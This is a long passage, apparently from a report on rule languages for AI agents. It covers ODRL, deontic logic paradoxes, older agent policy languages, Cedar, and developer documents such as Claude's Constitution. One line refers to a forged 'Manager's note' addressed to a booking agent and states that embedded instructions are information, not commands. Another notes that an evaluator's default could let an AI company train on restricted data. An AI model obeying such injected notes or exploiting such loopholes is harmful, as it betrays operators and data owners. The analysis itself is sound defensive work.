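A *constraint* is a condition on a whole rule, such as an end-of-year expiry date on a permission. A *refinement* narrows one part of the rule, for example by limiting a permission to print to resolutions of up to 1,200 dots per inch. A permission can also require the assignee to fulfil a duty first, such as paying €5 to play a song.

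Policies also come in types. An *Offer* proposes terms without granting anything, and an *Agreement* grants them to a named assignee. An industry can add its own vocabulary by publishing a *profile*. A program that doesn't recognise a policy's profile must stop processing the policy.

### Rules (3) and (4) in ODRL

ODRL can state the booking agent's rule (3), the ban on letting customer records out, as a prohibition. Rule (4), on telling the privacy officer within an hour, is then its *remedy*, a duty that applies only after a breach. With shortened identifiers, the policy could be:

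```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "travel:records-policy",
  "profile": "travel:odrl-profile",
  "prohibition": [{
    "assigner": "travel:company",
    "assignee": "travel:booking-agent",
    "action": "distribute",
    "target": "travel:customer-records",
    "remedy": [{
      "action": "inform",
      "informedParty": "travel:privacy-officer",
      "constraint": [{
        "leftOperand": "travel:hoursSinceBreach",
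        "operator": "lteq",
        "rightOperand": 1
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) defines "distribute" as supplying the asset to third parties, which fits rule (3) well. "Distribute" and "inform" belong to an optional list of common terms, so the policy has to name a profile. The company also has to define `hoursSinceBreach` in its profile, because no standard term measures time since a breach.

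None of the languages in the earlier sections can express this pair of rules so directly. But under the Recommendation, the prohibition's state oddly goes back to "not infringed" once the assignee has fulfilled the remedy. That makes some sense in W3C's own example, where a company that has indexed a dataset against the rules must anonymise it. But telling the privacy officer about a leak doesn't bring the records back, and the travel company would presumably want the leak to stay on record. The Recommendation also forbids attaching a further penalty to a remedy, so the travel company can't specify what should happen if the agent doesn't report the leak.

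### What happens when rules conflict

The agent needs customer records to do its job, so the company would probably add a permission to "use" them. ODRL arranges actions in a hierarchy, and "distribute" falls under "use". The policy now permits and prohibits sending records out. Its `conflict` property determines the result:

| Value of `conflict` | Agent reads a record | Agent sends a record outside |
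|---|---|---|
| `prohibit` | Permitted | Prohibited |
| `perm` | Permitted | Permitted |
| `invalid`, or not set | Whole policy void | Whole policy void |

A general permission with one exception is a natural thing to write, but the policy is void without the line `"conflict": "prohibit"`. A merged policy is also void if one supplier's terms use `perm`, another's use `prohibit`, and any of their rules conflict.

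The Recommendation doesn't specify what a program should do with a request that no valid rule covers. If the program allows whatever isn't prohibited, it can release the customer records.

In 2025, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth mathematically defined the main parts of the language in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*. They chose deny by default as the more cautious option, and recommended adding a property that lets a policy's author choose the default. They also departed from the Recommendation on conflicts. Under their definition of compliance, a policy with `conflict` unset stays in force and its prohibitions override its permissions. This is safer for the travel company, but a program that follows their paper would treat the same policy differently from one that follows the Recommendation.

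### Same policy, different answers

The community group is writing its own account of how an *evaluator*, a program that applies ODRL policies, should behave. In one example policy in W3C's draft, Billie may play a song and has a duty to pay €5, with the constraint "Sunday" attached to the duty. The draft treats the constraint as determining when the duty applies, so on other days the duty is inactive and Billie can play the song for free.

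Bonatti and colleagues followed the Recommendation's wording, which makes a duty fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied and somebody has performed the action. Under their definition, Billie must have paid before playing the song on any day, and the payment itself must have taken place on a Sunday. Applying both definitions to the draft's three test cases gives:

| What Billie does | Community group's draft | Bonatti and colleagues |
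|---|---|---|
| Plays on Tuesday without paying | Permit | Deny |
| Plays on Sunday without paying | Deny | Deny |
| Pays on a Wednesday, plays on a later Sunday | Permit | Deny |

The draft's reading is surely what a seller would mean by such a policy, but the paper's reading is closer to the Recommendation's text. Bonatti and colleagues noticed that the Recommendation's examples sometimes seem to use the other meaning. Fornara, one of the paper's authors, confirmed on the group's mailing list that the two definitions of compliance with a permission agree except for inactive duties.

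The booking agent's one-hour limit has the same problem. Under the Recommendation's wording, a message to the privacy officer counts only if the agent sends it within the hour. But if an evaluator treats remedies as the draft treats other duties, the duty becomes inactive after an hour, and an agent that hasn't yet sent the message no longer has to. The company could avoid this by making the hour a refinement of "inform", since the Recommendation and the draft both take refinements to describe the required action.

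ODRL also doesn't specify whether one payment covers one use or many. Suppose Bob may play a song if he pays €5, and he pays once and plays it twice. Bonatti and colleagues' definition permits both plays, which would suit a website where people register once. An evaluator written for a pay-per-view service would refuse the second play. ODRL's standard terms give a policy's author no way to choose between these readings.

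Duties that fall due later are harder still. "You may collect personal data but must delete it within a month" is an ordinary privacy rule. If a duty must be fulfilled before the permission takes effect, a company would have to delete the data before collecting it. The Recommendation's wording might instead mean that the company only has to *agree* to the duty beforehand, but the Recommendation doesn't define agreeing.

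A formal semantics would also keep different kinds of software consistent. Bonatti and colleagues show that if a decision point and an auditing program both implement their definition correctly, the auditor will never flag an action that the decision point allowed as a violation. Without a shared definition, a customer could do only what the seller's software allowed and still fail the seller's audit.

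### The draft evaluator and version 3

In the community group's draft, an evaluator takes a policy, a request and a *state of the world*, a record of relevant facts such as who has paid. An optional setting determines what happens to requests that the policy neither permits nor prohibits. The evaluator returns a report, but the section on the report's contents is still marked "Pending to be written".

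*Towards ODRL 3.0*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, criticizes the draft for describing the right answers through examples without giving an algorithm for reaching them. Some of the same researchers have built a reference evaluator with 68 test cases, so developers can at least check their programs against known answers.

They also argue that an algorithm alone won't be enough, because ODRL defines the terms in its constraints in a few sentences of English. Their example is a band that doesn't want people in the United States to download its songs. ODRL has a term for location, but a policy's author can attach it to the download, to the listener or to the whole rule. If it is attached to the download, it might refer to where the device is, where the server is, or where the internet provider is registered. If it is attached to the listener, it might refer to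 the person's citizenship or current location. They propose giving each term a structured description of what it measures and where software can find the value.

ODRL's editors have mostly left such details to the profiles that each industry writes. This works within an industry whose members agree on one profile, but Termont and colleagues expect it to produce many vocabularies and evaluators that can't work together. There is already some evidence of this in Europe's *data spaces*, arrangements in which organisations share data on agreed terms. Gaia-X's *An ODRL Profile to join them all for Data Spaces* (2026) reports that implementations use ODRL differently and proposes another profile to contain all the variants.

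A W3C workshop in London in July 2026 discussed a third version of ODRL. In *ODRL Open Issues*, Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino used AI to help extract requirements for that version from 22 papers, 155 reported issues and 713 mailing list messages. Iannella considers the original model "sound and robust" and wants to add a semantic model to it. Termont and colleagues would also change the original model, and their examples are persuasive. Every ODRL action has to count as either using an asset or transferring its ownership, so creating an asset has no obvious place. A policy also cannot forbid a musician to both remix and cover the same song while allowing either alone, because ODRL splits the rule into two separate prohibitions.

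The work will take years. The minutes of a June call (W3C, *Meeting*, 2026) show that the group planned for a new working group to first meet in October. By July, Iannella was proposing that it run from January 2027 to December 2028.

### Who uses ODRL, and what enforces it

W3C (2026) described adoption in its workshop announcement as "rapidly increasing" in data spaces, media and finance, but gave no figures. Iannella is more cautious, defining success in the workshop slides as production use in several sectors, "not just in research projects or standards discussions", which suggests that ODRL hasn't yet achieved this.

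The news industry has the longest record outside DRM. In 2006 publishers backed ACAP, an extension of robots.txt for stating terms of use. Quinn (2026) says in *From ACAP to RightsML* that it failed because search engines wouldn't honour it. ACAP then switched to ODRL, and in 2011 the project passed to IPTC, the news industry's standards body, which Quinn runs. IPTC renamed it RightsML and supplied two of the implementations that helped ODRL become a Recommendation.

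Changing the language didn't give publishers any more power over search engines. RightsML is better suited to an agency and a newspaper that already have a contract. Copyright and Technology reported that at least a couple of large publishing companies were using ODRL in 2018. This is modest evidence that ODRL was in real use and not only in trials.

W3C (2025) lists major publishers and newspapers among the adopters of TDMRep's short opt-out signal. This doesn't show that they use ODRL, because linking the signal to an ODRL policy is optional.

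In data spaces, a program called a *connector* often has to compare a supplier's offer with a customer's request. Mustafa, in a paper for the workshop, points out that the connector can't tell whether the two sides agree if a policy limits the size of a scanned object without specifying width, height or depth. W3C's *Workshop Agenda* (2026) includes a talk on enforcing ODRL in data spaces with software called the Eunomia DS Agent, so at least one team is working on enforcement, but this doesn't establish that any data space relies on the software for live traffic. Gaia-X admits that ODRL's usual notation is "NOT for normal Humans" and proposes a simpler one with arrows.

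Personal data stores, in which people keep their own data and let applications access it, are at an earlier stage. Champin and Wenning report in *Outreach & Engagement beyond W3C* that the W3C group standardising Solid, the best-known such system, plans to use an ODRL profile for requesting and granting access. In finance, J.P. Morgan presented at the workshop, according to IPTC's account, and the agenda lists a session on usage rights for market data.

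Copy protection on phones, an old use of ODRL, is therefore still the clearest case of software enforcing it. Businesses rely on contracts to enforce ODRL policies with each other. Contracts offer stronger enforcement than anything behind a typical P3P policy because the other party can sue, but only after a breach has happened and someone has noticed it.

### Terms for AI

W3C's *ODRL Profile AI Vocabulary* adds actions for what AI systems do with content, such as mining it for data. W3C (2026) announced the first draft on 27 May, and the draft carries a warning that it is very early and incomplete. It lists four existing vocabularies for opting out of AI uses, including the IETF's, and describes them as overlapping and unable to work together. The group hopes to map their terms to a common set. In June its members still hadn't agreed on the basics, and W3C's minutes record a concern that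 "data mining" might be too dated to be the top-level term.

The older problems carry over to the draft's one example. According to its description, a dataset may be used for AI training "only for the explicit purpose" of research and development. The policy itself permits training for that purpose and prohibits a separate action, "ai-augment". It has no rule against training for other purposes, so the restriction applies only if the evaluator refuses whatever the policy doesn't mention. An AI company whose evaluator allowed whatever the policy doesn't mention could train a commercial product on the dataset and claim to have followed the policy.

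This vocabulary covers what AI systems may do with content but not what an agent may do with its tools. Termont and colleagues come closer to the agent case with an invented scenario in which a band has an automated agent apply preset rules to requests to remix its song. The agent would have to find the rules that apply and check the request against them. If they clashed, it might make a counter-offer or refer the decision to a person. The 2018 standard defines no procedure for any of these steps.

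Iannella proposes enforcing ODRL policies by mapping them to existing systems, including Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Organisations would exchange terms in ODRL and keep their own languages internally. This division is sensible, and the travel company could then use a gate to enforce its ODRL prohibition. But whoever writes the mapping has to decide whether one payment covers one play or many, and two people could decide differently. The remedy would also need separate software, because a gate can't make the agent send a message.

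## What does deontic logic add, and where does it break down?

ODRL's permissions, prohibitions and duties still have no agreed mathematical definition, although logicians have studied the same ideas for decades. *Deontic logic* is the study of what follows from statements that somebody may, must or must not do something. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a modern field in 1951 by treating "obligatory" much as logicians treat "necessary".

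A deontic logic would be most useful to the travel company after something has gone wrong. A decision point can deny a request to send customer records out. But if the records leave anyway, the company needs software that can work out what the agent must do next. The best-known deontic logic cannot do this, and each repair has a drawback.

### Standard deontic logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out *standard deontic logic*, the usual benchmark. It has one basic notion, O(p), meaning "it is obligatory that p". Prohibition and permission come from it by definition:

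- p is forbidden when O(not p) is true.
- p is permitted when O(not p) is false. May(p) is short for this.

The formula p → q means "if p, then q" in a weak sense. It is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. The system adds three principles to ordinary logic:

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)) | If "if p, then q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory |
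| No conflicts | O(p) → not O(not p) | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Necessitation | If p is a logical truth, then O(p) | Whatever is logically true is obligatory |

The rule of necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, including that it either rains or doesn't rain. Logicians accept this oddity mostly because it places the system in a family of logics they already understand well.

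They explain O using *acceptable worlds*, the possible situations in which nobody breaks any obligation. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of these worlds, and permitted if it is true in at least one. The no-conflicts principle amounts to assuming that at least one acceptable world exists.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that a duty to post a letter seems to imply a duty to post it or burn it. The same thing happens to the booking agent once records have leaked. Write *r* for "the agent reports the leak to the privacy officer" and *d* for "the agent deletes the log":

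```
1. r → (r or d)            logical truth
2. O(r → (r or d))         from 1, by necessitation
3. O(r) → O(r or d)        from 2, by distribution
4. O(r)                    the agent's duty
5. O(r or d)               from 3 and 4
```

The agent could fulfil the duty in line 5 by deleting the log. One defence of the logic is that line 4 still holds, so an agent that only deletes the log has still broken a rule. This defence works as long as the software keeps all the duties together. But if one program derived line 5 and handed it to another as a task, the second program could delete the log and count the task as done.

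### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox is more serious because it produces a contradiction. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations such as rule (4), which requires the agent to tell the privacy officer if customer records leave the company.

Rules (3) and (4) alone don't produce the contradiction. It needs one more rule, which any company might adopt, that the agent should not raise false alarms. Write *k* for "the records stay in the company", and leave out the one-hour limit:

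```
1. O(k)                    rule (3)
2. O(k → not r)            no false alarms
3. not k → O(r)            rule (4)
4. not k                   the records have left
5. O(k) → O(not r)         from 2, by distribution
6. O(not r)                from 1 and 5
7. O(r)                    from 3 and 4
8. not O(not r)            from 7, by no conflicts
```

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so software that reasoned this way could derive a duty to refund every booking. Yet the three rules are sensible, and a new employee would know to report the leak.

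Lines 2 and 3 put the "if" in different places, but making them uniform doesn't help. If the company writes rule (4) as O(not k → r), the rule follows from rule (3) alone, because k → (not k → r) is a logical truth. O(not k → not r), a rule against reporting leaks, also follows from rule (3). If the company instead writes the false-alarm rule as k → O(not r), that rule follows from the fact that the records have left, regardless of the company's policy on false alarms.

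A 1984 version by James Forrester doesn't need the extra rule. In Forrester's example, a man must not kill his mother, but if he does, he must kill her gently. A company might forbid its agent to send records out, but require encryption if the agent does send them. Suppose the agent sends them. It then has a duty to send them encrypted. Sending them encrypted logically implies sending them, so by the reasoning in Ross's paradox the agent has a duty to send them, which contradicts the prohibition.

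According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians almost universally accept that the standard system can't represent such rules. In *Deontic Logic*, a 2013 survey of the field, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues call the system's name a misnomer because the system is "no longer considered a standard".

### What each repair gives up

*Dyadic* deontic logic gives up the weak "if". It has a separate operator for conditional duties, so that rule (4) becomes O(r | not k), "given that the records have left, reporting is obligatory". Bengt Hansson published an early system of this kind in 1969. Instead of dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, we can rank them:

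| Rank | Records | Report to the privacy officer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Stay in | No |
| Second | Leave | Yes |
| Joint worst | Leave | No |
| Joint worst | Stay in | Yes |

A conditional duty holds if it is met in the best worlds where the condition is true. In the best world overall, the records stay in. In the best world where they stay in, there is no report, and in the best world where they leave, there is one. All three rules therefore hold, even if the records have in fact left. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also uses a separate conditional operator and shows that, with it, Chisholm's original sentences can all be true together.

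The drawback is that line 7 no longer follows automatically. The logic contains a duty to report given a leak, and there has been a leak, but software needs another principle to conclude that the agent must report now. It can't apply every conditional duty whose condition is true, because the best world overall still contains no report. One answer is to consider only the worlds that remain possible, which after a leak are those where the records have leaked.

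*Defeasible* deontic logic allows a new fact to cancel an earlier conclusion. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires a derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. Once the records have left, software can't derive a duty to keep them in, so it never reaches line 6, and only the duty to report remains. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a similar approach in a relative of the programming language Prolog, where it treats norms as constraints that other considerations can override.

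Default reasoning handles exceptions well. One example in the 2025 paper on the subject is that you ought not to kill the dog Fido unless Fido is attacking a child. But a rule still applies after an agent breaks it. If the duty not to release records disappears when the agent violates it, an auditor can't tell a leak from an authorised transfer. The software would need to record violations separately from exceptions.

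*Input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, gives up the idea that rules are sentences that can be true or false. It treats each rule as a pair of a condition and a required result. The travel company would have these three:

```
(always, k)     (k, not r)     (not k, r)
```

Software puts in the facts and collects the required results. To handle violations, it sets aside as few rules as possible to make the results consistent with the facts. With "not k" as the input, it has to set aside the first pair, because that pair requires *k*. The second pair doesn't apply, and the third gives *r*, so the agent must report. The first pair stays in the company's rulebook, and the need to set it aside shows that someone has broken it. The standard versions still have Ross's paradox, because they count every logical consequence of a required result as required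 too.

This is probably the most natural of the three repairs for rule (4), since it resembles how rule engines already work. But when two rules conflict and dropping either would restore consistency, somebody still has to decide which has priority.

The company could also assign times to its duties, so that the duty to keep the records from leaking applies before the leak and the duty to report applies after it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists temporal solutions as one of five families. Assigning times works for rule (4) because the report comes after the leak. It doesn't work for the encryption rule, because the agent breaks the prohibition and fulfils the second duty in the same act.

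Logicians haven't agreed on how to fix this problem. One prominent system, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, turned out in 2017 to have conflicting conditions, and they published a revision in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) is a sign that the problem is still open.

### Two kinds of permission

Suppose the company tells the agent, "You may refund by card or by voucher." Most people would take this to mean that the agent can choose either. In standard deontic logic, May(card or voucher) means only that at least one of them is permitted.

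Adding the everyday meaning as a principle has disastrous results. Let *c* be a card refund and *x* be any other action, such as emailing the customer list to a competitor:

```
1. May(c) → May(c or x)                   already provable
2. May(c or x) → (May(c) and May(x))      the added principle
3. May(c) → May(x)                        from 1 and 2
```

Standard deontic logic runs into the paradox of *free-choice permission* when permission to do "A or B" is read as permission to do either one, because permitting one thing then permits everything. A policy author can avoid this by writing two permissions, one for each kind of refund, instead of a single permission that joins them with "or".

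A deeper difficulty is that standard deontic logic treats permission as the absence of a prohibition. It defines every action as obligatory, forbidden or optional, which leaves no room for gaps in the rules, but real rulebooks have many. If nobody at the company has considered whether the agent may book a table at a restaurant, the rules neither permit nor forbid it. Deny by default is a decision to forbid actions that the rules don't cover.

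An explicit permission also has effects that the mere absence of a prohibition doesn't. If the finance department has permitted the agent to refund $200 and the fraud team later forbids all refunds, the two rules conflict and someone has to resolve it. If the finance department had never mentioned refunds, the new rule would only fill a gap. Broersen and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of permission, one that makes an exception to an existing prohibition and one that limits what anyone may forbid in future, as a constitutional right does.

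### Conflicts and responsibility

The no-conflicts principle also has a practical drawback. If the legal department requires the company to keep booking records and the privacy department requires it to delete them, the standard system treats a correct description of this situation as a contradiction. Software for managing policies must be able to represent such conflicts in order to report them.

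The basic operator also doesn't specify who has to act. Rule (3), that customer records must not leave the company, describes how things ought to be. If a human employee emails the records to a friend, the rule is broken, but not by the agent. Logicians address this by adding an operator that means "the agent brings it about that p". The company can then distinguish "the agent must not cause a leak" from "the agent must prevent leaks", which is a much larger job.

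The same operator can express that an agent must not settle a matter either way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stranger must not bring it about either that your child is disciplined or that your child isn't. The travel company might likewise want its agent neither to accept nor to reject a customer's legal claim.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

The best-known early attempt to turn a law into software used hardly any deontic logic. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. The rules ran in Prolog, which works backwards from a question to the facts needed to answer it. Simplified, the first was:

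```
X is a citizen from date D if
  X was born in the UK on D, and
  D is 1 January 1983 or later, and
  a parent of X was a citizen or settled in the UK on D
```

By December 1983 about 150 rules were running on a computer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the complete act would need about 500. The program prompted users for facts such as a person's date of birth and could explain each conclusion by listing the rules it had used.

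The act suited this treatment because it mostly defines who is a citizen. The untranslated pages mostly covered offences, amendments to other laws, and decisions left to the Secretary of State. The experiment therefore shows that software can apply detailed legal definitions, but it gives little evidence of how well software can handle duties and what happens when people break them.

Even within the definitions, the program couldn't settle everything:

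- *Vague terms.* The act refers to "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The program could only give qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".
- *Missing information.* A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as a citizen "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. A straightforward translation therefore took unknown parents to be unqualified ones and denied the baby citizenship, the opposite of what the act intends. The team got round this by having the program ask the user about the parents.
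- *Later discoveries.* If the parents turn up and neither qualifies, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion. The act doesn't cover this case.
- *Hypothetical conditions.* Some people qualify if a relative would have become a citizen "but for his having died". The team had to work out what the drafters meant and write extra rules for it.
- *Discretion.* The Secretary of State may relax certain time limits in special circumstances. The program could include a rule that applied if the minister decided to do so, but it couldn't predict or judge the decision.

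Sergot and colleagues suggested that an airline could use the same method for its ticket refund rules. The method would suit the travel company's rules (1) and (2), which depend on amounts and approvals. For rule (5), it would produce answers like "the agent may send this message, if that isn't pestering", which at least shows what someone with judgement has to decide.

The team also found that there was no rigorous way to prove a translation correct. They wrote rules and revised them when a later section of the act required something different. For instance, "parent" had to become "parent on a given date", because a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a 2022 assessment by a research project on computer-readable law, classes the program as a proof of concept.

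### KAoS, Rei and Ponder

In the early 2000s, researchers built policy languages that did include duties. They were designed for software agents, programs that acted for people or organisations across a network long before language models existed. Two of these languages were KAoS, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and Rei, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Ponder, an older language from Imperial College, was for managing networks and other distributed systems.

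A KAoS policy could permit an action, forbid it, require it, or waive a requirement. Rei had the same four types and called a waiver a *dispensation*. Kagal, Finin and Joshi's *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment* gives the example of a man who no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife remarries.

Rei could also attach a *sanction* to a prohibition, and Kagal, in *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0*, allows a sanction to be a new obligation. The travel company could therefore write rules (3) and (4) like this:

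```
<deontic:Prohibition rdf:ID="NoRecordsOutside">
  <deontic:actor rdf:resource="#BookingAgent"/>
  <deontic:action rdf:resource="#SendRecordsOutside"/>
  <deontic:sanction rdf:resource="#ReportLeak"/>
</deontic:Prohibition>

<deontic:Obligation rdf:ID="ReportLeak">
  <deontic:actor rdf:resource="#BookingAgent"/>
  <deontic:action rdf:resource="#TellPrivacyOfficer"/>
  <deontic:endingConstraint rdf:resource="#OneHourAfterLeak"/>
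  <deontic:sanction rdf:resource="#SuspendAgent"/>
</deontic:Obligation>
```

The last sanction applies when an agent doesn't report in time. ODRL's remedies can't cover that case, and XACML's obligations can't express the pair at all. Rei also had messages that changed the rules while the system was running. A manager could delegate a right to a colleague and later revoke it, and a command created an obligation for whoever received it.

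Rei also let each policy choose whether anything it didn't mention was forbidden, permitted, or left open. KAoS offered the first two options, called "tyranny" and "democracy".

*Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* (Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) compared the three languages by writing the same policy in each. The policy let professors' agents send students their final grades only in encrypted form and after the institute's director had approved. All three languages could express this, but the KAoS version took more than thirty lines of XML, while the Ponder version took ten lines.

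Tonti and colleagues favoured KAoS and Rei, whose policies use shared definitions of concepts, or *ontologies*. Software can work out from an ontology that a ban on communication covers encrypted communication, which lets it find conflicts between rules written at different levels of detail. Several of these researchers had developed KAoS, and *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages* (De Coi and Olmedilla, 2008) describes their paper as "rather an argument for ontology-based systems".

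Ponder's policies referred to specific operations in a program, so engineers could turn them into working Java code with little effort. KAoS policies were more abstract, so a programmer had to write an enforcement point for each kind of action on each system. For the grades policy, the enforcement point had to find the professors' agents and intercept every attempt to send data to a student, which could mean adding code to the agents.

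Rei had no enforcement. Its engine could report that an agent had an obligation, but the agent decided whether to fulfil it, and could first compare the consequences of complying and not complying. *Enforcing Policies in Pervasive Environments* (2004) added enforcement for mobile devices, but only as a proof of concept.

This weakness is probably the main reason why KAoS and Rei stayed mostly in research projects, while Ponder's developers could cite wider use. The notation was another obstacle. KAoS needed a graphical editor to hide it from users, and its developers were already preparing to move to a new ontology language when the comparison was published. *OWL-POLAR*, which describes a later policy language for agents, offers another explanation: earlier languages either covered too few kinds of policy or made reasoning too complex.

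Gates on tool calls would now save KAoS's developers much of the work of enforcing permissions and prohibitions, but not the work of enforcing obligations. KAoS needed separate software to detect unmet obligations or help fulfill them.

### What a language with only permit and forbid loses

The policy languages companies use most have taken little from deontic logic beyond its vocabulary. They avoid its paradoxes by not making the inferences that cause them. A Cedar engine checks each request against each rule and never derives new duties from old ones. Cedar rules can't produce Chisholm's contradiction because they can't require anything.

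The price is that an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. The travel company can get partway to rule (4) by blocking everything else until the agent reports:

```
forbid(
  principal == Agent::"booking",
  action,
  resource
)
when { context.unreportedLeak }
unless { action == Action::"tellPrivacyOfficer" };
```

This gives the agent a reason to report if it has other work to do. It has no effect if the conversation with the customer has ended and the agent has no more calls to make. Other software also has to detect the leak, set `unreportedLeak`, and track the hour.

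A language without obligations also can't waive one, for instance when the privacy officer already knows about the leak. The company can't state in the policy what should happen after a breach, so those instructions end up in program code or a document for staff, where the solver can't check them against the other rules. For a single duty like rule (4), the company may do better to have the software that detects the leak notify the privacy officer, rather than rely on the agent.

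## What can rules in ordinary language say, and do agents follow them?

English can state the booking agent's rule (5), that it must not pester customers, without first defining pestering, but none of the formal languages in the earlier sections can. Most of the rules that agents work under in late 2026 are in ordinary language, including many that could be written in Cedar. No separate program evaluates these rules, so whether an agent follows them depends on the model's training and on how much weight the model gives to the text it reads.

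### Where an agent's prose rules come from

The company that develops a model writes the most general rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, sets out the values and priorities the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves a similar purpose with more explicit rules. OpenAI issued the first version in 2024 and, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), revised the spec on 18 August 2026.

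These documents reach the model mainly through training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution with Claude as the main reader. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wrote the Spec mainly for people, who can use it to judge whether a model's behaviour is intended or a bug.

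An *operator*, Anthropic's term for a business that builds a product on the model, writes the system prompt. The travel company's five rules would go there. Programmers write *instruction files*, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and keep them beside a program's code. In such a file, a programmer might tell a coding agent to run the tests before it finishes and never to edit the payments folder.

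| Rules | Author | How they reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Model Spec | The model's developer | Mainly training |
| System prompt | The operator | Context, in every conversation |
| Instruction file | Programmers on a project | Context, when the agent works on that project |
| Handbook or procedure | Any organisation | Context, if the agent opens the document |

An operator can change a system prompt in a minute, but a developer that changes its document has to retrain the model. OpenAI says that training may lag behind the text.

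Both companies rank the sources of instructions in case the instructions conflict. OpenAI's *chain of command* puts the company's own hard rules first, then instructions from developers (OpenAI's word for operators), then those from users. Defaults that a user can override rank below these. For example, the Model Spec has a default against abusing the user, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one.

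Anthropic also ranks itself above operators and operators above users, but less strictly. Operators can't remove certain user protections, and Claude may refuse a request from Anthropic that it considers unethical. Claude should treat instructions inside an email, a web page or a tool's output as information, not as commands. Under that principle, the forged "Manager's note" in the first section has no authority over the booking agent.

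Instruction files are harder to rank because files that deserve different levels of trust can look identical to the model. A file that the user's own team wrote plausibly has the team's authority, while a file in code downloaded from a stranger deserves no more trust than a web page.

XACML's combining algorithms also settle conflicts, but a program applies them the same way every time, whereas a model has only learned a tendency to favour the higher-ranked source.

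### What prose can state

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have clear central cases and a fringe where their meaning doesn't settle whether they apply, a feature Hart later called *open texture*. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a group that wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out probably wouldn't serve the rule's purpose. So a reader may need to know the purpose of a rule even when its words are clear.

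"Pester" has an open texture too. Three messages in a day about an unpaid balance would be pestering. Three messages in a day about a flight that the airline keeps rescheduling would not. The travel company could write a rule that software can check:

```
forbid(
  principal == Agent::"booking",
  action == Action::"sendMessage",
  resource
)
when { resource.messagesToday >= 2 };
```

This blocks the third message about the flight and allows two sales pitches every day. The company can add an exception for flight changes, and another for hotel closures, but it has to think of each one beforehand. The English rule covers cases that nobody foresaw, because the agent decides each case when it arises, but the company can't be sure what the agent will decide.

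Prose can also rely on the reader to infer a rule's purpose. In an example from Askell and colleagues, an airline's system prompt forbids the agent to discuss current weather, even if a customer asks. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays. Askell and colleagues want Claude to assume a similar reason and tell customers that it can't discuss the weather.

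Suppose a customer asks whether to pack a coat. The rule's wording forbids an answer based on today's weather, but its presumed purpose hardly applies. An agent that reasons from the purpose can be more helpful, but if it has guessed the purpose wrong, it breaks a rule that the airline meant literally.

Developers also use prose for considerations that the model has to weigh. OpenAI tells its models to minimise irreversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the goal, and balance both against finishing the task quickly. A Cedar policy cannot state that one consideration counts for somewhat more than another.

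### What prose can hide

Rule (2) requires a manager's earlier approval of the same booking for any refund above $200. Suppose a manager has approved a $300 refund on booking 4471, and the agent now wants to refund $900. Whether it may do so depends on which of these conditions the company had in mind:

```
when { resource.refundApproved }
when { context.amount <= resource.approvedAmount }
```

The first allows the $900 refund and the second doesn't. A programmer who writes the rule in Cedar must decide whether the booking record should store a yes or an amount, and will probably ask someone. When the rule is written in English, its author, the manager and the agent can each assume a different answer without noticing.

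A rule can be ambiguous even when it gives a number. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work under company handbooks, one of which requires a laboratory result from the past six months. The sample on file is dated 29 September 2025, and the task takes place on 30 March 2026. The test's designers counted calendar months, so the result expired the day before. But a clerk who treats six months as 26 weeks, half of a 52-week year, would accept it, because 182 days have passed. A formal rule would have to specify the method of counting.

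Careful authors can remove much of this ambiguity and still write in English. OpenAI wants its rules to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The Model Spec has one rule against lying and another in favour of warmth, so OpenAI added an explanation that politeness doesn't justify white lies. It found that its staff could often agree once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. But authors who don't take this care can still write ambiguous rules in English.

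### How well models keep their rules

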